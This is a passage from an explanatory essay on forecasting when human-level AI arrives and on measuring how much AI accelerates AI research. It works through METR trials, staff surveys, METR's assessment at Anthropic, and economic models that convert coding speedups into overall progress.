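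Counting researchers' work instead of years doubled Davidson's central estimate to 8%, and counting the compute used in the largest systems raised it to 15%. After averaging these estimates and allowing for the possibility that AGI can't be built, he put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18% for 2036.

These estimates deliberately leave out any evidence about how close AI is to the target. In the threshold model, for example, 10 failed units count the same whether researchers have made no progress or have nearly finished. Leaving out this evidence made the estimates a useful starting point in 2021, but it is a serious omission now that AI systems do much of the coding at AI companies.

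Cotra used past failures to adjust only the low end of her compute estimates. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have done it, since DeepMind had used that much on AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. She ruled out anything below that level and made values up to 10²⁷ less likely. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and 10% from the short-horizon anchor, but less than 5% from each of the others. Because the plausible range extends to 10⁴¹ FLOP, failure near the bottom is only weak evidence about how much compute is needed.

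### Many requirements

Human-level AI may also depend on several separate achievements. Davidson's examples include human-level vision, language, planning and social skills, or technical advances such as better memory and learning from fewer examples. Suppose a forecaster lists ten requirements and thinks each is 90% likely to be met by 2035. If the requirements are independent, the chance that all ten are met by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For an even chance of meeting all ten, each would have to be about 93% likely.

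Having to meet several requirements can move the date much later. If there are ten, each with an independent distance that is log-uniform from 2 to 50 years, the median is 10 years for any one requirement but 40 years for the slowest. Progress on the other nine does little to bring the date forward. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single part of a research problem may account for almost all of its difficulty.

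But the requirements aren't independent. Improvements in large neural networks have made AI better at translation, programming and mathematics together, and a method that meets one requirement will often help with the next. If the first requirement had a 90% chance of being met, and meeting it made each of the other nine 98% likely, the chance of meeting all ten would be 0.9 × 0.98⁹, or 75%. Forecasters should therefore estimate how likely each requirement is given that the earlier ones have been met. Those who estimate each one separately and multiply the probabilities will usually get a date that is too late.

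Adding requirements moves the date later if a forecaster calculates the overall probability from them, but not necessarily if the forecaster sets the overall probability first. Davidson fixed the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research and then divided the problem into independent parts, and the chance of AGI by 2036 went up slightly. Needing several achievements makes success in the early decades unlikely, so more of the fixed probability falls later, and 2036 is eighty years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. His model also makes no assumption about how many parts researchers had completed by 2020, so only one might have been left.

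There may also be more than one way to reach the target. Alexander recounts an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI earlier than the Bio Anchors forecast because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find a different approach in the meantime. If two independent routes each have a 35% chance of succeeding by a given date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%.

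### The last few tasks

Even a single measure of capability can hide a long tail of hard tasks, because "virtually all cognitive tasks" includes some that are much harder for AI than others. If most tasks require a middling amount of progress before AI can do them, the share it can do follows an S-shaped curve as AI improves, rising quickly through the middle and slowly at the end.

On a logistic curve, the progress needed to reach a share p of tasks is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose it takes four years to go from 50% of tasks to 90%. At the same rate of progress, going from 90% to 99% takes another 4.4 years, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes 4.2 more. The share therefore takes nearly nine years to rise from 90% to 99.9%, whereas someone extrapolating from the earlier average of ten points a year would expect it to reach 100% in one year.

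Nobody has shown that cognitive tasks follow this curve, and the real tail could be thinner or thicker. But the calculation shows how much the date depends on the wording of the milestone. On the same curve, going from 90% to 95% takes only 1.4 years. A 95% threshold would avoid most of the tail if it applied to tasks, but the AI Futures Project's test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI applies it to remote jobs. Each job combines many tasks, so an AI that can do 95% of tasks might be unable to do most jobs from start to finish.

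The tail of hard tasks also looks shorter than it did a few years ago. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had resisted specialists for decades. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, or judging which ideas are worth pursuing, on problems with checkable answers. Forecasters had good reason to expect both abilities to come late. Their arrival so close together suggests that a general method can solve many hard tasks at once, which also weakens the argument from independent requirements.

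Both successes were on work that can be checked by computer or against a known result. Designing useful evaluations for METR, which the models failed to do, depends more on judgement. If the remaining tasks are mainly of that kind, success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how long they will take. The strongest case for a late date now rests on work where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

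### How a growing speedup shrinks the tail

All of these calculations measure the distance to the target and leave out any speedup from AI. A constant speedup divides every possible wait by the same number, so the tail stays just as long relative to the median. A speedup that grows with progress shortens the longest waits by the largest proportion, because those waits come from the most distant targets, where the speedup is greatest.

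Take the earlier example, in which D is log-uniform from 2 to 50 years. Suppose that AI gives no help at first, and that each year's worth of progress adds 0.1 to the speedup, so that s(x) = 1 + x/10. The arrival formula then gives

T = 10 × ln(1 + D/10)

| | No speedup | Constant speedup of 2 | Growing speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait if D = 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| Wait if D = 10 (the median) | 10 years | 5 years | 6.9 years |
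| Wait if D = 50 | 50 years | 25 years | 17.9 years |
| Mean wait | 14.9 years | 7.5 years | 7.9 years |

With no speedup or a constant one, the mean wait is about 50% longer than the median. With the growing speedup, it is only 15% longer. The growing speedup helps less than the constant one if the target is close, but it cuts the longest wait by almost two-thirds. A forecaster who expects a growing speedup can therefore be very unsure how hard the target is and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. In a later model that Davidson built for Open Philanthropy, AI's growing help shortened the time between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them from about 12 years to 5.

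The tail shrinks this much only if AI keeps getting better at helping with the remaining work. If the speedup in the example stopped growing once it reached 2, the wait for D = 50 would be 27 years instead of 18. The speedup could stop growing if the hardest tasks required slow experiments, or data that only years of use in workplaces can provide.

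## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The arrival formula divides the remaining distance by the speedup, so overestimating the speedup by half makes the date too early by as much as underestimating the distance by a third. Randomised trials can show that AI caused a change in speed, but METR has run them only on programming tasks. Surveys can cover everything a researcher does, though they record impressions. The pace of progress at a whole company is closest to the speedup in the formula. It is also the hardest to attribute to AI, because a company changes in many other ways while its AI improves.

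### Trials with software developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Because the assignment was random, a difference in completion times too large to be luck had to come from the AI.

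The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5.

This slowdown is weak evidence about AI in 2026, because the developers used early-2025 tools and probably had less to gain from them than newcomers to the code would. The error in their own estimates matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of such estimates.

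METR then ran a follow-up study with newer models. The raw data implied a speedup factor of 1.04 to 1.2, depending on the group of developers. METR explained in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the true figure was probably higher, because some developers expected AI to help and so refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and that AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes each but makes no difference to the other five. The total falls from 10 hours to 6 hours 40 minutes, a speedup of 1.5. If the developer leaves out of the study four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the remaining six falls only from 6 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. The measured speedup would then be about 1.13, even if the study randomised those six tasks perfectly.

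Many developers also now run several AI agents at once on different tasks. A developer who supervises three agents might finish three tasks in an hour, but each task still takes an hour, so timing the tasks individually shows no gain. METR now considers this design unreliable and is looking for alternatives. The trials therefore provide a rough lower bound on the speedup for programmers using the models of that period. They provide no direct evidence about choosing experiments or interpreting results, which are a large part of AI research.

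### What researchers report about themselves

Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 1.25 for a September 2025 model. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed they were getting the same uplift while AI was slowing them down, so the staff's estimate alone is compatible with no gain.

The rise to an average of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview is harder to dismiss, although comparing a median with an average may exaggerate it. In an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy AI users, discussed by the LessWrong user wunan, the median was 2 but the mean was above 3. Wunan suspected that even these figures were inflated, given how much the developers in METR's trial had overestimated their gains.

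People may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical employees who each did four hours of work in every hour without tiring. The speedup has to cover meetings, reading and thinking as well as programming. The essay calls a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely and gives about 1.55 times as a low-confidence guess.

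Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey in arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR replied that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

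That report used the survey to reassure readers that AI was not yet doing too much. The same weaknesses would undermine a survey that seemed to show a huge speedup. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so outsiders also couldn't inspect the survey.

In May 2026, METR published its own survey, which asked participants separately how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become, two things people tend to conflate (METR, 2026). The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. METR expected a gap in this direction. Someone who can make a chart in ten minutes instead of thirty may make many charts that would not have been worth half an hour.

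The participants put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every seven months. That is much slower than the doubling time of roughly two months implied by Anthropic's surveys. The difference is unsurprising, because METR's participants weren't all at the front of the field. METR also saw tentative reasons to think the answers were too high. For example, its own staff gave lower ones.

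The later estimate of about 12 came from informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which the company's staff voted with emoji. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports 12 as the average answer for the most capable internal model, while *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes it as the highest. METR gave the polls little weight because people had put little thought into their answers.

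If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's effect by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in the 2025 trial, an estimated uplift of 4 would become 2.7, and 12 would become 8. There is no particular reason to expect the error to stay the same as tools and working habits change, but the true uplift would be close to 1 only if the error were several times larger than in the trial.

### Counting the code

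Records of output avoid the problem of memory and enthusiasm, though someone still has to decide what the output is worth. In a June 2026 account of how it was automating its own work, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. (Merging adds finished code to the shared codebase.)

Researchers do much besides programming, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) estimated the effect on research output using several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. In all of the models, coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could get done. Kwa works at METR but was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

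As a simplified example, suppose that research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, if everything else stays the same. Then eight times as much code doubles the output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. But if AI writes twice as many lines as a person would to do the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. The answer therefore depends on the quality of the code, which a count of merged lines doesn't measure.

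### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving overall and then tried to judge how much of the change came from AI, rather than building up an estimate from individual gains.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR, which includes measurements from several stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

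METR called this access unprecedented, but according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the team could not search Anthropic's systems freely, and the company turned down some of its requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

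One useful item was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A model's public release can come months after researchers began using it, and some models are never released. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on a single timeline.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

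The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include, and it assumes one particular distribution of task difficulty. An index of this kind has to estimate task difficulty and model capability at the same time. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks therefore counts as a bigger advance if those tasks lie far apart in difficulty than if they lie close together. Other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

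| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, with a one-time jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement, using evidence it could not publish | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

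A milestone that is ten years away at the unaided pace would take about nine years at a constant 1.1 times that pace, and about three and a half years at 2.9 times. The benchmark data alone therefore make it likely that Anthropic has sped up, but they don't show whether the increase is small or large.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers together makes it harder to apply the Anthropic result to the whole field. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. EconoTimes adds that overfitting to benchmarks and Anthropic's comparatively slow progress before late 2025 could have pushed the main estimate too high. Anthropic's models also now score near the maximum on many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

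The unreleased models make it less plausible that a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared explains all of the apparent acceleration. The public models alone could fit such a jump with no change in the underlying pace, because Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above Anthropic's old trend line, compared with nearly six points for Mythos Preview. But the unreleased models stayed on the faster trend. Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card (the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model). A smaller acceleration combined with a jump, as in dprkay's version, remains possible.

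METR based its overall estimate of about twice the earlier rate partly on evidence it had to withhold, and its team wasn't unanimous. METR restricted the conclusion to well-specified tasks, whose results can be judged by a computer or against a clear standard, and was unsure how far the gains carry over to open-ended work.

### How much of it is AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main reason progress was still fast.

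METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was still mainly assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen what they called "signs of life".

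The most direct challenge to the 80% came soon after METR's findings appeared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024. In mid-to-late 2024, the rate at which the best models gained ECI points roughly doubled, just as the first reasoning models appeared. Companies train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The speedup was mainly in OpenAI's models, and nobody attributed it to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nostalgebraist asks why this second doubling should have a different cause, when Anthropic could simply have adopted the same training method later.

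This would fit several of METR's findings. Including other developers reduced the measured acceleration, as it would if they had already made the switch during the comparison period. In its April 2026 study of four capability metrics, Epoch AI also attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models. And since OpenAI's faster pace lasted, a lasting increase in pace at Anthropic doesn't by itself indicate AI-assisted research.

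But the objection doesn't account for everything METR considered. METR already thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025, and it cited AI mostly to explain why progress was still fast a year later. It also had internal measurements that nostalgebraist did not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out that the reasons for this judgement were redacted. Readers can't yet tell whether the measurements answer the objection.

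Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different argument, about the computers that researchers use to test ideas. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for testing them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and Anthropic doubles the compute for experiments to match, progress also doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is less than half of the increase. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the growth in experiment compute is taken out. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because experiment compute can grow faster than the compute used to train the final model.

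Whether to credit the extra compute to AI is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic would not have bought it without AI to use it, AI caused the whole increase in pace, though part of it indirectly. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because the future pace depends on what is causing today's. A new training method may raise the pace once. AI's help should keep growing as models improve, but if it needs a matching increase in experiment compute, it can grow only as fast as companies can obtain the computers.

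### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed evidence including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

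METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected them. It took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticised redactions.

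There is still some reason to trust the judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its members seem to have changed their minds because of the evidence. But even if Anthropic published the withheld evidence, it might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

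An earlier episode shows that a company's public estimate can leave out details of its private one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

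Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2, so the difference between "not yet 2" and "about 2" matters even though it is negligible as a measurement. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. She also calculates that doubling overall progress would take a labour uplift of roughly 10, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the Slack polls.

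### Better measures of automation

METR has proposed several ways to get evidence that depends less on impressions or a single company's goodwill. For staff surveys, it recommended larger samples, more neutral framing and finer answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other indicators that would change before AI research had sped up a great deal.

METR is also exploring automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave. An analyst or another AI can read what an agent did and estimate how long a person would have needed. Unlike a randomised trial, this doesn't require anyone to work without AI. But it has the same problem as METR's survey question about speed, because time saved on a task matters little if nobody would have done the task by hand.

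The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, offers a cleaner test of research progress. Because the standard is fixed, anyone can see how quickly the record falls, and METR has classified which contributions came from people and which from AI agents. But the experiments take minutes and need little computing power, so the results may be a poor guide to research on the largest models, where testing a single idea can require a great deal of it.

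A company could also report what share of its research AI carries out. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This measure would show how close a company is to full automation, but not how fast its research is progressing. AI could lead nine-tenths of a company's projects while progress ran at only twice the old rate, if those projects all had to wait for the same computers.

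## Converting a research speedup into faster overall progress

A tenfold gain in coding speed produces a much smaller gain in s, the overall speedup in the arrival formula. To convert one into the other, a forecaster has to account for the rest of a researcher's work, the computing power that experiments need, and the progress that comes from bigger training runs rather than better ideas. The forecaster can also run the calculation in reverse to find how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled.

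### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same rule, Amdahl's law, applies to any job with several parts. If a share β of the work goes g times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

U = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

Suppose coding is half of a ten-hour project and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project now takes five hours of other work and half an hour of coding, so the overall speedup is about 1.8. If coding took no time, the project would still take five hours, so the overall speedup can't exceed 2.

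| Coding's share of the work | Speedup if coding is 10 times as fast | Speedup if coding is free |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The limit on how much faster overall progress can get depends only on the work that AI doesn't speed up. Making coding even faster therefore soon adds little, but using AI for the remaining work can raise the limit a lot.

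Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. When code is quick to write, they can try five versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to build. The law therefore underestimates the overall speedup in research. Economists have formulas that allow for this kind of substitution.

### What eight times as much code implies

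Kwa used these formulas to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies about *researcher uplift*, which is labour uplift for everything a researcher does. The simplest is the *Cobb-Douglas* form, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. A 1% increase in code raises output by about β%. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

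The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that code and other work can replace each other to a particular degree. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 under Amdahl's law, 1 under Cobb-Douglas, and higher if one input can more easily replace the other. For each value of σ, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to choose to write eight times as much code.

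| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift comes out almost the same whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, extra code soon loses its value and researchers move their time elsewhere, so they would write eight times as much only if coding had become enormously faster. If it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on code, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to produce the same eightfold increase.

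On these assumptions, strict bottlenecks don't fit the data at all. If the other half of the work can't go any faster, researchers can't use more than twice as much code, yet Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much.

This reasoning assumes that researchers write code only when it is worth their time. A sceptic could accept the bottleneck and conclude that much of the new code is of little use. Kwa says people at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for browsing the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI also writes longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

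Kwa's central estimate is that AI's code is 1.83 times as long, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, researcher uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. If AI's code is instead 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the useful increase is 2.7-fold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls further, to 1.6. A smaller β has a similar effect.

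All these figures assume that AI helps only with coding. If it also makes the other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.83 rises to 3.22. Kwa's overall guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

### From researcher uplift to a date

Faster researchers still need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli used a formula from Redwood Research to combine labour with experiment compute. It is another Cobb-Douglas form, with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. It gives the pace of algorithmic progress, which is the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability.

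Larger training runs also contribute to overall progress. In effective compute, the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of past progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute. If AI makes algorithmic progress A times as fast while training compute grows as before, the overall speedup is

s = (2/3) × A + 1/3

The table applies both formulas to several estimates of labour uplift, with experiment compute kept on its old path. The last column shows how long it would take, at a constant speedup, to reach a milestone that would take ten years of unaided progress.

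| Labour uplift | Source of the estimate | Algorithmic speedup (A) | Overall speedup (s) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in METR's follow-up trial | 1.11 | 1.07 | 9.3 years |
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.27 | 1.18 | 8.5 years |
| 2.5 | Kwa's guess for coding agents | 1.66 | 1.44 | 7.0 years |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.7 years |
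| 12 | Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 3.4 years |

The trial's 1.2-fold speedup in programming would bring the milestone forward by only about eight months, even on the generous assumption that AI helps as much with the rest of research. If AI made coding ten times as fast, and coding were half of the work, research labour would be 1.8 times as productive under Amdahl's law and 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas. Overall progress would then be 1.26 to 1.59 times as fast, and the milestone would be 6.3 to 7.9 years away.

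A surprisingly high uplift can also change the forecast by changing the estimate of D. Redwood Research wrote in spring 2026 that if it came to believe in a genuine fourfold uplift, its median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from 4 years to about 1.3. Raising the uplift from Redwood's own estimate of 1.55 to 4 increases s from 1.18 to 1.76, which alone would shorten the wait only to 2.7 years. Redwood attributes almost all of the change to concluding that AI was already closer to the milestone.

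### Cotra's calculation in reverse

In November 2026, Cotra worked backward from her conclusion, based on METR's findings, that AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's overall progress. She asked how much AI must be speeding up the researchers to have that effect.

AI's research help isn't making training compute grow any faster, so algorithms have to supply the whole increase. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds of ordinary progress, or 3 times as fast if they account for half. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. For example, Lifland and colleagues calculate an AI-caused speedup of 1.7, which requires algorithms to improve only about twice as fast.

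Researchers have only rough estimates of the share of progress that comes from algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates in which algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cites growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips. If training compute grows at that rate, algorithms account for 48% to 66% of progress. These shares happen to reproduce Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

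Epoch AI warns, though, that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may also come from a few methods that work better in larger training runs. If so, speeding up research without larger runs would produce less progress than the formula implies.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, so each has an exponent of 0.5. If compute stays on its previous trajectory, the rate of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Using Redwood Research's exponents, Kwa calculates that doubling research progress takes only about 3.5 times the labour, but this leaves out the contribution of training compute. Including it raises the requirement to 5.3 times.

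Cotra then accounts for the fact that ideas get harder to find. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more computers each year. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas faster, but the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. So AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

Suppose the total research input, combining labour and experiment compute, must double with each year's worth of algorithmic progress to keep the pace steady. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast for four months, they make ten months of progress, six more than usual. Those extra six months raise the required input by a factor of √2. If labour has to supply the whole increase, it must double, because total input rises only with the square root of labour. The labour uplift needed to keep algorithms improving 2.5 times as fast would therefore go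 from 6.25 to 12.5 in four months.

Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift is now perhaps tenfold, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less. Making every researcher ten times as fast helps much more than having ten times as many employees, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate each other's work. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

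### If compute matters more

Squaring the algorithmic speedup is right only if the exponent on labour is 0.5. If the exponent is a, an algorithmic speedup of A requires a labour uplift of A^(1/a). Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The next table shows how the required uplift varies over that range, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Exponent on labour | Uplift for algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
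|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times the one it observed. Staff had reported an uplift of 4, so the required uplift would be about 40, close to the highest figure in the table. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this estimate. It calculated a required uplift of about 5 using its own numbers and about 8 using the AI Futures Project's.

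The staff polls' figure of about 12 is close to Cotra's 10, but this doesn't show that labour and compute are equally important. With an exponent of only 0.3, an uplift of 12 makes algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast and overall progress 1.74 times as fast, which is almost exactly the speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

The Cobb-Douglas form may be wrong, because it implies that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a more general formula and got conflicting results on whether labour can readily replace research compute.

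If extra labour can't substitute for compute, the speedup from labour uplift has a ceiling. Suppose that an uplift of L makes algorithmic progress 2/(1 + 1/L) times as fast. An uplift of 10 would make it 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour would no more than double its speed. Without extra compute, overall progress would then be at most 1.67 times as fast. Redwood Research favours a Cobb-Douglas model, but trusts its own version only for increases of less than about 30-fold in either input.

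### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra's most striking conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within about a year.

The arrival formula shows how strong the compounding has to be. Suppose overall progress is now twice as fast as the unaided rate.

| How the speedup changes | Years of unaided progress covered in the next 12 months |
|---|---|
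| Stays at 2 | 2.0 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 2.9 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 4.3 |
| Doubles every 3 months | 10.8 |

Whether any of these is enough depends on the distance to superintelligence. The median distances in Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast add up to 118 years between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. To cover that within 12 months, a speedup that starts at 2 would have to double about every six weeks. For a forecaster who thinks the distance is ten years, the last row of the table is enough.

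For progress to keep accelerating, the uplift also has to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the earlier illustration, the required uplift doubled every four months, or eightfold a year, just to keep overall progress at twice the old rate. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 4 to about 12 between April and October, which is equivalent to ninefold growth in a year. On those assumptions, even this increase would do little more than maintain the current pace. But if each year's worth of algorithmic progress required only 40% more research input instead of twice as much, a 2.7-fold rise in uplift each year would be enough, and ninefold growth would produce rapid acceleration. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which can't be inferred from the present speedup.

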